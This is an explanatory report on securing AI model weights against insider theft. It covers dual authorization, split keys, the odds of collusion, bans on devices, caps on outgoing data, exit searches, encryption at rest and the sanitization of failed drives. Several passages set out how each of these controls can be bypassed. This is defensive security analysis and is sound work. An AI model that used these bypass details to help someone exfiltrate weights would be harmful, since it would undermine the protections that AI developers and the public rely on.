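Suppose an engineer needs to copy a model's weights to a second datacenter to serve customers. Under dual authorization, the engineer submits a request that specifies the exact files, the destination, the reason and when the permission should expire. The system sends the request to a listed approver other than the engineer, preferably one the engineer did not choose.

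The approver should see the command that the system will run, because a summary written by the requester could be false. To approve it, the approver uses a physical security key, which is harder to steal remotely than a password. The system then runs only that command and records it in a log that neither person can edit.

For operations on weights, Thiergart and colleagues require at least one of the two people to be a custodian with the top clearance. They also want a physical limit on how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave, the isolated area where systems work directly with the weights. Larger transfers would travel on encrypted drives. These transfers would need both forms of the rule, with two approvals for the command and two people to carry the drives.

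Dual authorization can fail in several ways even when both approvers are honest:

- An engineer with direct access to the storage system can copy the files without making a request at all.
- The administrator of the approval system can add a second account to the list of approvers and use it to approve his or her own requests.
- Someone who borrows or steals a colleague's security key can act as both people.
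- A script that looks harmless can fetch and run other instructions after the approver has read it.

To close these gaps, a company has to require two approvals for changes to the approval system itself and remove every route to the weights that bypasses it. The second task is much larger, because research and maintenance tools built over many years may provide such routes.

### Splitting a key so that several people must act

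An approval system is software, and whoever controls the software can bypass it. A split key gives stronger protection. The company encrypts the weights and divides the key among several people, so that no single person has enough information to decrypt the weights.

The simplest way to split a key between two people is to give each of them half, but this makes the key much easier for either one to guess. Someone who knows 6 digits of a 12-digit code has to try at most a million combinations instead of a trillion.

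In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that avoids this problem by dividing a secret into *n* shares. Any *m* shares are enough to recover the secret, while *m* − 1 shares reveal nothing about it. Pedersen gives the example of 20 shares with a threshold of 8.

When *m* = 2, the company can use a straight line. Suppose the secret is 1,234. The company picks a random slope, say 166, and draws the line *y* = 1,234 + 166*x*. The first holder gets the line's height at *x* = 1, which is 1,400. The second gets its height at *x* = 2, which is 1,566, and the third gets its height at *x* = 3, which is 1,732. Any two holders can draw the line through their points and follow it back to *x* = 0, where its height is the secret. One holder alone has a single point, and a line through it could cross *x* = 0 at any height. For larger thresholds, the company uses a curve that takes *m* points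 to determine. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a holder can't learn anything about the size of the secret from one share.

Choosing *m* and *n* means trading the risk of theft against the risk of loss. With 3 of 5 shares, any three holders can steal the key together, and the company can lose two shares without losing the key. Raising the threshold to 5 of 5 makes theft harder, but then one resignation or lost smartcard makes the weights unreadable. Giving one person sole control is dangerous for the same reason. In 2008, the only administrator of San Francisco's critical network locked the city out of it for weeks and initially refused to reveal the passwords, even in jail.

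A long-running example is ICANN, which coordinates the internet's address system. It split a recovery key among people from outside its staff, and at least five must take part to recover it. Each has a smartcard that contains one share. ICANN locks a separate set of smartcards, used to operate the key, in safes inside a secure room. This works for rare operations that can be planned weeks ahead. An AI company that starts new servers every hour can't assemble five people each time, so it is more likely to split a master key and let machines handle the everyday keys.

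Splitting a key protects it only while the shares are apart. When the holders combine them on a machine, an administrator who controls it could copy the whole key. Companies therefore combine shares inside tamper-resistant hardware or use newer methods in which each holder's device does part of the calculation and the whole key never exists in one place. Negligence in personnel security would also jeopardize multi-person control, according to IANA's *KSK Personnel Security Policy*, which covers the staff who manage the address system's main key.

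### Standards and company practice

NIST's control AC-3(2) lets each organization choose which commands need two approvals. NIST suggests rotating the duty among staff to reduce the risk of collusion. It also tells organizations to consider the danger of waiting for a second approval when public or environmental safety requires an immediate response. A mapping by the Secure Controls Framework lists a nearly identical control in the latest revision of NIST Special Publication 800-172, a set of stricter requirements for sensitive government information held by contractors.

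Thiergart and colleagues consider dual authorization especially important because private companies can't vet people as thoroughly as governments can. They call for enforcing it with split keys or software that collects several approvals, rather than by written policy alone.

AI companies have described dual authorization mostly for access to weights. In *Frontier Model Security* (2023), Anthropic recommended a design in which nobody has permanent access to critical systems. Employees instead get temporary access by asking a coworker and giving a business reason. The stricter protections Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 included two-party authorization for access to model weights. OpenAI wrote in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) that access to storage containing model weights requires approval from several people.

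These statements concern computer systems and don't mention two-person presence in data halls. They also leave out the figures that would show how well the rule works, such as how many people can approve a request and how often they refuse one. Verifying that the companies do what they describe is a separate problem.

### The arithmetic of collusion

Suppose that 4 of a site's 200 technicians are corrupt and that the site has 10 sensitive repairs a day. If technicians work alone, each repair has a 2 percent chance of going to a corrupt technician, which amounts to about 73 repairs a year.

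If the site instead assigns two technicians at random, 6 of the 19,900 possible pairs consist of two corrupt people. The chance that a given repair goes to a corrupt pair is about 0.03 percent, or 66 times lower. But over the 3,650 repairs in a year, the chance of at least one corrupt pair is 1 − (1 − 6/19,900)^3,650, or about 67 percent.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| How the site assigns people | All-corrupt teams among possible teams | Chance of at least one in a year |
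|---|---|---|
| Pairs from 200 people, 4 of them corrupt | 6 of 19,900 | 67% |
| Pairs from 200 people, 2 of them corrupt | 1 of 19,900 | 17% |
| Pairs within four crews of 50, with all 4 corrupt people in one crew | 6 of 1,225 in that crew | 99% |
| Teams of three from 200 people, 4 of them corrupt | 4 of 1,313,400 | 1% |

The row for crews is probably the most realistic of the four, because technicians can pair up only with people on the same shift. It assumes each crew does a quarter of the repairs. Corrupt technicians who join the same crew gain a lot, so operators should rotate people between crews as well as partners.

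The calculation also assumes that all the corrupt technicians know about each other. One who doesn't know about the others would have to sound out colleagues, and 196 of the other 199 are honest and might report the approach. That risk is a large part of the rule's value, and the percentages don't include it. But a foreign intelligence service that has placed or recruited several people can introduce them to each other.

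Random assignment keeps two conspirators from choosing each other, but if they can wait, it only delays them. In the example with four corrupt technicians among 200, two of the corrupt technicians are paired about once every 11 months. A state that wants a model's weights may be willing to wait that long. At 40 repairs a day, the wait falls to less than three months.

Pedersen cites a study by Bunn and Glynn of casinos where people from different parts of the casino had to agree on a count of cash or chips. A datacenter could similarly pair its own employee with a contractor's. If all four corrupt people work for the contractor, they can never form a pair. But if each employer has 100 of the technicians, two of them corrupt, then 4 of the 10,000 possible pairs are corrupt, which is slightly worse than pairing everyone at random. Mixing employers therefore helps mainly when the problem comes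 from a single weak employer.

Criminals can also coerce two honest people. In 1983, armed robbers entered a warehouse of the security company Brink's-Mat near Heathrow Airport. Opening the vault required two guards, and the robbers forced both to cooperate by pouring flammable liquid over them. An employee had told the robbers which two guards to threaten. In 2004, a gang in Northern Ireland took hostages from the households of two bank officials, who then let the gang into the vault after closing time. The gang took £26.5 million.

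Keeping the key holders' names secret and spreading the holders across several cities both make this kind of attack harder. A delay also helps. Banks were already using time locks, which keep a vault shut until a set hour, when an American bankers' committee discussed them in 1904. An AI company could wait a day between approving a large export and starting it, and notify several other people who can cancel it.

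A corrupt or coerced pair will probably get past the two-person rule eventually, so the company also has to limit what any pair can do. Two technicians who steal an encrypted drive get nothing useful unless they also have the key. RAND points out that most uses of a model don't require unrestricted read access to its weights, so a company can provide interfaces that let staff use the weights without copying them. Limiting the rate of outgoing data gives guards and analysts time to react, since copying four terabytes of weights at 100 megabits per second takes almost four days.

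### How well a second person catches mistakes

No published study measures how often two-person rules stop insiders in datacenters. The closest large body of evidence comes from hospitals, many of which require a second nurse to check certain drugs before a patient gets them.

When two nurses check a medication, the check can be independent or primed. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the right drug and dose from the prescription without knowing the first nurse's answer, and then they compare. In a primed check, the first nurse gives the answer and asks the second to confirm it. Primed checks are faster, but the second nurse may miss an error because people tend to see what they expect.

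In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook, Li and colleagues observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients at a children's hospital. Observers recorded how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who did not know how a dose had been checked then compared the observed doses with the medical records to find errors.

Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses did a primed check for 92.5 percent of these and an independent one for only 36 doses, or 1 percent. They skipped or didn't finish the check for the rest. Errors were not significantly less common with a double check than without one (odds ratio 0.89, 95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), a result compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm.

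Where the policy did not require a second check, nurses chose to do one for about a quarter of the doses. The odds of an error were 29 percent lower for those doses. Nurses may pay more attention to a check they asked for themselves. The study did not assign the checks at random, so the difference may also arise because more careful nurses ask for more checks.

Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* and found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors. They rated only three studies as good quality. One found a significant reduction in errors, another found none, and the third reported only how often staff followed the policy. Across the review, compliance ranged from 52 to 97 percent. Only three of the 13 studies reported whether they distinguished independent checks from primed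 ones.

This evidence applies only partly to insiders. The nurses were trying to catch honest mistakes, whereas a thief hides the theft, so a second technician may be even less likely to catch it. But a second technician may be useful mainly as a deterrent, which is not a second nurse's role. A dishonest technician doesn't know whether the partner will notice and risks prison if the partner does. The hospital results are most relevant to dual authorization, because an approver who reads a colleague's request and clicks a button is doing a primed check.

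Pedersen describes an experimental system for independently checking computer commands, ISE-T ("I See Everything Twice"), by the computer scientists Potter, Bellovin and Nieh. Two administrators separately make the same change to copies of a system, and the change takes effect only if the results match. When the researchers asked test users to plant a hidden way into the system, the users all chose different methods and locations, so ISE-T detected every attempt. Two conspirators could still agree on a method beforehand. The system also doubles the work for every honest change, so it makes more sense for rare and dangerous commands than for everyday administration.

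### Rubber-stamping, cost and delay

Critics of dual authorization often point out that busy people approve almost anything. An engineer who gets 30 legitimate requests a day from trusted colleagues will soon stop reading them. The hospital results support this concern.

A company can make approvals more meaningful by requesting fewer of them. Routine jobs can run through automated systems whose code two people have already reviewed, leaving only unusual commands for human approval. The approver can also enter the destination or the model's name from a separate record instead of confirming what is on the screen. Security staff can occasionally send fake requests to see who approves them. Even a careless approval has some value, because it records a second person's name and the requester can't be sure in advance that the approver will be careless.

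Two-person presence costs more because it takes up a second person for the whole job. If a large site has 40 repairs a day and each takes 45 minutes, the second technician adds 30 person-hours a day, or about 11,000 a year. At 1,800 working hours per person, that is about six more full-time technicians. At $75 an hour including overhead, they would cost about $820,000 a year, less than a tenth of the value of the $10 million server rack that disappeared on the way to Texas in 2026. If vendors' technicians do all the repairs and each needs two escorts, the escorts spend 60 person-hours a day.

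Cost is therefore a weak objection to a two-person rule for a company that spends billions on a site. Hiring is harder, because the extra people must be qualified technicians with the right clearance. Thirty hours a day averages out to 1.25 extra people on duty around the clock, but failures are not evenly spaced, and when several servers fail at once, some repairs will have to wait for a second technician. A training job can continue during the wait if the site has spare servers.

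Dual authorization takes less time per request but interrupts more people. Each double check in the children's hospital took an average of 6.4 minutes. At that rate, 50 approvals a day would take more than five hours. A researcher who waits an hour for someone in another time zone to approve an experiment loses more time than the approval itself takes. Such delays help explain why the experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about measures that slow down research.

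Laboratories that handle dangerous germs have had a similar debate. Pedersen cites a 2009 report by a US Defense Department task force, which saw the two-person rule as a potential way to counter insiders but called it onerous, expensive and physically dangerous for the second person. The task force also thought that using the rule to monitor staff would hurt morale by treating everyone as a suspect. A federal advisory board on biosecurity repeatedly declined to recommend a national mandate and left the decision to each institution. Yet laboratories have had serious insider cases. In January 2009, a researcher left Canada's highest-security laboratory with 22 vials of biological material, and its managers did not know the vials were missing until border officers found them almost four months later.

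The safety objection to a two-person rule is weaker for a data hall than for a room with Ebola virus, because the second person faces less danger. The concern about morale still applies. Managers can reduce it by applying the rule to everyone who does a given task, including themselves, and by explaining that it protects honest staff from false accusations when something goes missing.

The Defense Department task force also thought video could be better than a second person at detecting and deterring misuse in a laboratory. A datacenter could let one qualified technician watch three repairs remotely, which would cut the extra labor in the example from 30 hours a day to 10. The remote technician would see less, especially inside a server, and could not physically stop anyone. Video might be enough for replacing a cable or power supply, but a second technician at the rack seems worth the additional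 45 minutes for a drive that may contain readable weights.

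## Keeping data-bearing devices from crossing the boundary

Someone who gets past the locks and the two-person rule still has to get the data out of the building. Operators use two bans to prevent this. The entry ban keeps phones, USB sticks, laptops and other personal electronics out of the data hall. Under the exit ban, nothing that holds data may leave the site until staff have sanitized it, which means making its contents unrecoverable.

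The entry ban has to cover many kinds of device. NPSA's *Data hall risks for owners* treats any equipment that can store, record or transmit text, images, video or audio as a security risk, which would include a smartwatch. People can also use devices to bring attacks in, and RAND cites the reported case of a Dutch mole who aided the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran. Data can also be lost by accident. RAND's examples include the loss of a USB stick holding Heathrow Airport security files, which led to an investigation in 2017.

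### What holds data in an AI server

A data-bearing device keeps its data when the power is off. An AI server and the network around it contain several kinds:

| Component | What it may hold |
|---|---|
| Data SSDs | Weights, checkpoints and training data, often several terabytes per drive |
| Boot drives | The operating system, logs, saved passwords and sometimes encryption keys |
| Flash memory on the management controller | Firmware, network settings and administrator passwords |
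| Flash memory on network cards | Firmware; cards with their own processors may also have many gigabytes of storage |
| Drives in network switches | The switch's operating system, configuration and passwords |
| Flash memory on accelerator boards | Firmware and identity data |

Only the data drives, the boot drives and some network cards can hold a large part of a model. The smaller chips matter because they store passwords. If a company uses the same administrator password on thousands of servers, one discarded management controller could give a thief access to all of them.

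Switches are easy to forget. SEM's *5 Mistakes Companies Make When Retiring IT Equipment* attributes such oversights to incomplete inventories. SEM sells shredders, so it benefits when companies destroy more equipment, but switches do commonly store their configuration and passwords.

Accelerator memory is a lesser concern because it loses its contents soon after the power goes off. It also shares a package with the processor, so a technician cannot unclip it like an ordinary memory module. RAND cites research on cold-boot attacks, in which an attacker recovers encryption keys from a computer's main memory before they fade. Chilling the memory gives the attacker more time. Such an attack is much harder on an accelerator, and the theft of one is mainly a loss of expensive hardware.

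### Copying times and network caps

A model with one trillion parameters takes up one terabyte at one byte per parameter. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold that much. Many models also work reasonably well at four bits per parameter, which halves the size. The time a thief needs to copy the model depends on the route:

| Route | Speed | One terabyte | Half a terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
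| Fast external SSD | 1 GB per second | 17 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Memory card | 100 MB per second | 2.8 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Capped network link | 1 MB per second | 11.6 days | 5.8 days |
| Tightly capped network link | 400 KB per hour | 285 years | 143 years |

RAND suggests the tightest cap in the table, 400 kilobytes an hour, for results leaving a server where researchers can run any code on the weights. They can still send data in quickly.

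At SL4, RAND calls for hardware that limits the total output of all network connections from a protected system, for example low-bandwidth cables. An administrator can't raise a hardware limit by changing a setting. RAND gives 5 percent of the weights per year as a possible limit. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes per second. The table's cap of 1 megabyte per second is about 600 times higher.

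A thief would need 20 years to get a one-terabyte model out under the 5 percent cap, but may not need all of it. A four-bit copy would take 10 years. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parts to process each word. RAND warns that even a quarter of such a model might provide dangerous capabilities, and a quarter of the four-bit copy would take only two and a half years. RAND therefore recommends assuming that the useful size of a model is at least ten times smaller than its actual size.

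Collusion also weakens a cap. RAND suggests that approved researchers could each have a monthly output quota of one gigabyte, with no more than about 50 accounts in total. One researcher would need more than 40 years to take half a terabyte, but 50 researchers working together, or one hacker with access to all 50 accounts, would need ten months.

A tight cap is hard to combine with a public service. If a thousand customers each receive 50 tokens (word fragments) per second, at four bytes per token, their answers total 200 kilobytes per second, more than 100 times the 5 percent cap. Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing the traffic by removing the model's written reasoning from its answers or summarizing results before they leave the Weight Enclave. They assume that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and they call for other controls where it isn't. They have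 not yet decided how tight the cap should be.

The experts RAND interviewed had a heated debate about such caps. Some called them incredibly useful and thought they would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm it. The experts may have disagreed partly because they had different systems in mind, since a cap suits an isolated research cluster much better than one that serves millions of customers.

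Caps also do little to protect small secrets. At 400 kilobytes an hour, almost 10 megabytes can leave in a day, which is enough to hold a lot of research code.

Network caps don't stop someone from carrying out weights on a memory card. To fill the card, the thief needs a port that accepts it, access to readable weights and enough time, so the search at the exit is only one of the controls that matter. If the ports are open, a technician with a fast SSD could copy 2.7 terabytes during a 45-minute repair. A technician with a slower device could leave it plugged in and collect it on the next visit. RAND recommends routine sweeps of the premises for unauthorized devices, for example every month, but if copying takes three hours, a technician could easily plug in a device and remove it between sweeps.

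### Lockers, company tools and closed ports

At a site with a strict entry ban, technicians leave their phones and watches in lockers before entering the data hall. NPSA says lockers, signs at the entrance and camera monitoring can increase compliance. It also suggests a register of authorized devices, with controls on taking them into and out of sensitive areas. If people need phones for safety, the operator can provide ones without cameras or apps.

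The operator also has to replace everything else that people used their own devices for. Technicians need company laptops, flashlights and testers that never leave the site, and someone should count these at the end of each shift. They also need a way to log in without a phone code and a number their families can call in an emergency. Without these, people will find excuses to keep their phones. Hearing aids and insulin pumps with wireless connections need individual approval because their users can't leave them in a locker.

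Microsoft lets only approved devices onto its datacenter floors. Governments are stricter with secret material. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warns about phones, wireless keyboards and other radio devices in facilities, especially devices that can record or transmit. Thiergart and colleagues would ban all wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video conferencing equipment from Red Zones. Remaining equipment would have to use cables, and staff would have to remove or disable its wireless parts. It is unclear whether the camera ban includes security cameras. If it does, staff could not watch repairs by video.

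The entry ban matters most in RAND's proposal for researchers who need complete freedom to work with the weights. They would work in a room whose computers have no outside network connection and no usable USB or Bluetooth. They could run any code and see unlimited output, but no storage device could enter or leave. RAND considers this promising for the most flexible work, though costly and hard to scale. It also warns that ensuring nobody is carrying digital technology may become harder. A hidden memory card alone is useless if the ports really are closed, but a tiny camera could still record the screen.

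Closing the ports protects a server even if someone gets a device past the door. Google says it removes or disables exposed ports on its servers and locks the rest in firmware. It also monitors storage drives for tampering and, in some places, keeps whole racks behind locked doors with alarms. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests similar enclosures for network equipment, to block access to console ports and factory reset buttons.

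Google's servers also report unexpected events, such as someone plugging in a device or opening the case. One signal alone might be harmless, but an alarm from a rack door followed by one from a server's case might count as a high-risk event. The software can then stop the sensitive programs on that server, wipe their data, cut the rack off from the network and move the work elsewhere. Google says this prevents an attacker who reaches a machine from extracting any data, but it offers no test results to support the claim.

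Genuine repairs set off the same alarms. In a hall with dozens of repairs a day, the system has to check which servers have work orders, or it will keep wiping machines needlessly. An insider with a valid work order would benefit from the same exception. The operator can narrow the exception to the events that the repair should cause, so that a missing drive still sets off the alarm when the work order is for a fan.

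Some ports have to stay open, including drive slots, which technicians have a legitimate reason to use when they replace drives. Where the hardware allows, Google uses attestation to help keep unauthorized devices from joining the system.

### Searching people and freight on the way out

Microsoft screens everyone with full-body metal detectors when they enter and leave the datacenter floor. It has another checkpoint at the building exit and does not allow keys to leave the site. ServeTheHome, a trade publication, describes metal detectors at the exit from Google's datacenter floor as well. In buildings owned by other companies, Google runs its own metal detectors, cameras and biometric checks, independent of the owner's. This makes it harder for a corrupt guard employed by the owner to let someone out with a drive.

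Metal detectors are good at finding large objects such as drives in metal cases, but less reliable for memory cards, which contain very little metal. The operator can make the detector more sensitive, but it will then react to more zippers and belt buckles. If 400 people leave each day and 2 percent of them set off a false alarm, guards will deal with about 2,900 false alarms a year and may never see a real theft. Pocketless clothing and a separate changing room help. Body searches find more but are intrusive, and the law may restrict them.

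Random searches are cheaper. In a memorandum of August 28, 2025, the Department of the Air Force (2025) required installation commanders to hold random entry and exit inspections, at least quarterly, at vaults and storage rooms with large amounts of classified material. The inspections were meant to keep prohibited devices out and to check that anyone taking classified material out had permission.

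Under the memorandum, each commander sets a schedule, such as inspecting every third or fifth person for one or three hours. Inspectors might check pockets, wrists and bags, but the Department of the Air Force recommended that they look without touching. If they find something suspicious, they stop and report it to investigators. They also log the date, the number of people inspected and the results. A military lawyer has to review the procedures. The memorandum was to lapse after one year, or earlier if a permanent rule replaced it.

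The minimum frequency gives little protection against a single theft. Four three-hour inspections a year cover 12 of 8,760 hours. If inspectors check every fifth person, a thief who leaves at a random time has about a 1 in 3,650 chance of being inspected. Deterrence depends on people not knowing how rare the inspections are.

A datacenter could instead search a random fifth of the people who leave on every shift. Someone who steals one drive on each of ten days would have an 89 percent chance of being searched at least once. If searchers find only half of the hidden drives, the chance of getting caught falls to 65 percent. But a thief with a whole model on one card has to leave only once, and has a 10 percent chance of getting caught. Random searches are therefore much better at stopping repeated small thefts than the theft of a model.

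Equipment also leaves in boxes, on carts and in the trash. The usual control is a gate pass, a form that lists each item, its serial number, the reason for its removal and the person who approved it. A guard compares the form with the item's label, and someone at the destination confirms that it arrived. Google puts barcodes and asset tags on its hard drives and scans them from installation until they leave service. Its loading docks are physically separate from the rest of the datacenter, and a guard must be present for every shipment in or out.

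A gate pass accounts only for the items listed on it, so a thief can hide a small drive inside a broken server that has a valid pass, or switch the labels on two drives. Guards should open some of the boxes, and the company should compare the passes with the servers' own records of which drives they contain. Waste containers need similar checks.

### Why searchers miss rare items

Guards at a datacenter exit may search for years without finding a stolen drive, and people are bad at finding things they rarely see. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

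In the best-known experiment, published in 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for targets in artificial images of baggage. When the share of bags with a target fell from 50 percent to 1 percent, the share of targets they missed quadrupled, according to the summary in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Later experiments found a similar pattern. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes miss rates rising from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent, or higher, only because targets became rarer.

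The effect may be larger for extremely rare items. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of searches. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports their results from a game with 78 kinds of illegal items. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared in more than 1 percent of searches, but only 27 percent of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15 percent. A stolen drive at a datacenter exit would probably be even rarer.

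Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe showed expert mammogram readers the same cancer cases twice, once among few other cancers and once among many. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the experts missed 30 percent of the cancers when cancer was as rare as in normal clinical work and 12 percent when it was common. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95 percent for airport baggage screeners, but that figure is extreme and rarity is unlikely to be the only cause.

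The rarity of targets mainly affects how searchers decide. Caruso and colleagues explain that searchers still distinguish targets from harmless objects about as well as when targets are common, but need more evidence before reporting one. They also give up sooner. In eye-tracking studies summarized in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people looked directly at fewer objects when targets were rare.

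The effect is hard to remove, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls it particularly stubborn. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including slower responses and two people searching together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was adding short periods with many targets, during which people learned whether they were right. This also produced more false alarms. Since searching in pairs did not help, a second guard at the exit may not be a reliable safeguard.

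A datacenter could copy the change that worked by having security staff regularly carry hidden dummy drives through the exit and tell the guards immediately afterward whether they had missed one. These tests would also measure how well the searches work. The extra false alarms matter less than in medicine, because they only delay someone by a few minutes, whereas a false alarm in breast screening can lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

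Feedback can also make searchers more likely to miss rare items. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which the low-prevalence effect appeared only when people learned after each search whether they were right, probably because the feedback kept reminding them that targets were rare. A guard never hears about the drives that got through, but does learn that alarms came from harmless items such as belt buckles. The combined effect is hard to predict.

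Most of these experiments used images on a screen, so the miss rates don't carry over directly to pat-downs or bag searches. Even with a metal detector, a guard has to decide what caused each alarm, and guards get bored. No published study measures how often datacenter guards miss a hidden drive. Until one does, operators should assume that a determined thief has a good chance of getting a small device through the exit.

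### What a stolen drive contains

Encryption at rest, in which a server encrypts data before writing it to a drive, limits the damage when a search fails. RAND recommends it for weights even at SL1. At SL2 it calls for 256-bit encryption, with the keys in a separate key management system.

In a good arrangement, the server gets the key over the network when it starts and keeps it only in memory, so a stolen drive is useless on its own. The drive yields everything, however, if the thief can also get the key or avoid needing it:

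- The key is on the server's boot drive, and the thief takes both drives.
- The drive encrypts its own data, but nobody has set a password for it. It will then decrypt the data for any computer.
- A security chip in the server releases the key at startup without contacting any outside system, and the thief takes the whole server.
- A program crashed and saved the contents of its memory, including readable weights, to an unencrypted boot drive.

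Encryption at rest also does not stop someone from copying files from a running server. The server decrypts them for any program that has permission to read them, so closed ports and limited accounts still matter when every drive is encrypted.

Splitting data across many drives gives some protection too. If a storage system spreads a one-terabyte model evenly over 200 drives, each drive holds 5 gigabytes, or half a percent of the model. RAND says it is unclear whether a thief could make any real use of 1 percent of a model's weights, but that this may change. A thief who takes one drive a month would also get pieces of different checkpoints, which may not work together because training changes the weights.

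Servers that answer customers' questions are more exposed than those in the training cluster, because each may keep a full copy of the model on a local drive so that it can restart quickly. Some backup drives also hold a full copy. If one of these drives is unencrypted, anyone who steals it has the whole model, so an operator who has to set priorities should encrypt them first, even if the training cluster seems more important.

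Splitting data across servers is a poor substitute for encrypting it because engineers change how data is stored for other reasons, such as speed. If they start keeping a whole copy on each server, they may forget to tell the guards.

### Warranty returns and vendors' tools

Hardware vendors often want a failed part back before they replace it under warranty. The exit ban then costs money, because the operator has to either give up the warranty claim or sanitize a part that may no longer be able to carry out an erase command.

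The simplest policy for data drives is never to return them to the vendor. Many vendors offer contracts that let the customer keep failed drives, at a price that is small compared with the value of a model. An operator can reasonably return a failed accelerator after checking what its flash memory contains, because accelerators are expensive, their main memory holds no data without power, and the manufacturer may need to examine the device to find out why it failed.

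Network cards and server motherboards fall between these two cases. Their flash memory is usually too small to hold an AI model but may contain passwords. Before returning one, staff should change every password it might hold and replace its stored settings. They also need to know the exact hardware model, because two network cards that look alike may have very different amounts of storage.

Vendors' technicians also want to bring in devices, such as a laptop with diagnostic software or a USB stick with new firmware. The operator can install the diagnostic software on one of its own laptops, which stays on site. Thiergart and colleagues require files from outside to stay in a staging area, physically separate from the internal systems, until they pass screening.

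A device ban is hardest to enforce when an important system has failed and the vendor's laptop seems the quickest way to fix it. At SL5, RAND would forbid connecting outside devices to the isolated network even to investigate a critical failure. This puts confidentiality ahead of availability, so the company has to accept a longer outage. A manager losing money every minute is badly placed to make that choice, so someone outside the repair team should have to approve any exception.

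### Drives that travel with permission

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues would also require some people to carry data out of the building. It doesn't allow direct network connections between Weight Enclaves at different sites, so anything too large for an enclave's output cap has to travel on encrypted drives. These authorized drives would cross the same boundary that the exit ban is meant to close.

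The flow could be large. Companies increasingly want to train one model at several sites, which requires the sites to exchange updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may be impossible under their rule. They mention a speculative alternative in which the sites exchange updates once a day on physical media. An eight-terabyte drive that takes ten hours to arrive moves data at an average of 222 MB per second, more than 200 times the speed of the link capped at 1 MB per second.

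The argument for using drives is that stealing one requires someone to be near it, while hackers can attack a network link from anywhere. The drafters are unsure whether companies can protect long-distance links against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row, and have asked for evidence. If the links prove safe enough, companies will have to transport fewer drives.

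However, regular shipments make theft easier. Guards get used to seeing people leave with drives, so they may not notice an extra one in the case. A corrupt courier could also swap an encrypted drive for a blank one and claim that the drive failed in transit.

The most important way to reduce these risks is to encrypt each drive so that only hardware at the destination can unlock it, and never to send the key with the courier. If a drive is stolen, the company then loses a day's work, but the thief can't read the model. Staff at the destination should check the serial number and seal, and raise an alarm if a drive is late. Couriers should use a separate exit, so that the guards at the ordinary exit never have to let anyone leave with a drive.

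The organization also has to control what goes onto the drives. RAND requires several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, to approve any full copy of the weights. They approve a fixed number of copies in advance, which prevents a courier shipment from becoming an easy way to make an extra one.

### Screening inspectors under an international agreement

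Exit searches could also help countries check that others are keeping to an agreement about AI, such as a limit on the size of training runs. Many of the technical methods for checking compliance would take years to develop. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that physical access to datacenters can often substitute for these methods in the meantime. Inspectors could visit, count the chips and install cameras.

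A country would be reluctant to admit foreign inspectors who might steal its models. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, look for ways to verify compliance that also protect models, data and code from theft. Applying the entry and exit bans to inspectors is a low-tech way to do this. It might work as follows:

1. Both countries examine the inspectors' instruments before the visit and seal them.
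2. The inspectors leave all their own electronics outside and go through a search.
3. They do their work with an escort, using only the approved instruments.
4. The instruments stay in the building after the visit, so that they can't carry data out.
5. Guards search the inspectors again, and the inspectors leave with only a short written report that the host has read.

Inspectors also have a reason to watch the exit. Scher and Thiergart say the main goal of counting chips and installing cameras would be to make sure declared chips don't leave their datacenters. The host would search people for data while the inspectors watched for chips. Neither side could fully trust the other's guards, so they might have to staff the exit jointly.

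Inspectors would be hard to search, because an intelligence service could train them and supply devices made to escape detection. But they would have no accounts on the servers, and they couldn't easily spend three hours alone with an open port. The host's best protection is probably to limit what they can connect to, though neither this nor a search would stop them from remembering what they saw.

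The inspectors would also have to keep track of drives. Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips, so that a group of, say, 128 could answer users' questions but not take part efficiently in a much larger training run. Couriers could get around this limit by carrying training updates between sites on drives, at least for kinds of training that need to exchange updates only once a day.

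## Destroying data on failed and retired hardware

Under the exit ban, an operator has to sanitize every data-bearing device before it leaves the datacenter. Failed drives are the hardest case, because they may not respond to an erase command even when their memory chips are intact, and someone with the right equipment can read those chips directly. Few people would notice a missing failed drive, because no server is using it.

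### Why data survives deletion

On most computers, deleting a file only marks its space as free, and the contents remain until new data overwrites them. The owner of a hard drive can erase these contents by overwriting the whole disk, because the drive normally writes new data in the same physical location as the old.

An SSD instead stores data as electric charge in flash memory cells. The cells are grouped into pages, and the pages into blocks. The drive can write a single page but has to erase a whole block at once. To change a page, it writes the new version to an empty page and updates an internal map. The old version stays on the chip until the drive erases the block containing it.

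Flash cells wear out after a limited number of erasures, so the drive spreads its writing over all of them, a technique called wear leveling. Drives also contain more flash than the user can access, to replace worn-out blocks. A draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) gives the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of flash, of which the user can access only 900. Software that overwrites those 900 gigabytes cannot control which cells the drive uses, so old data may remain in the others.

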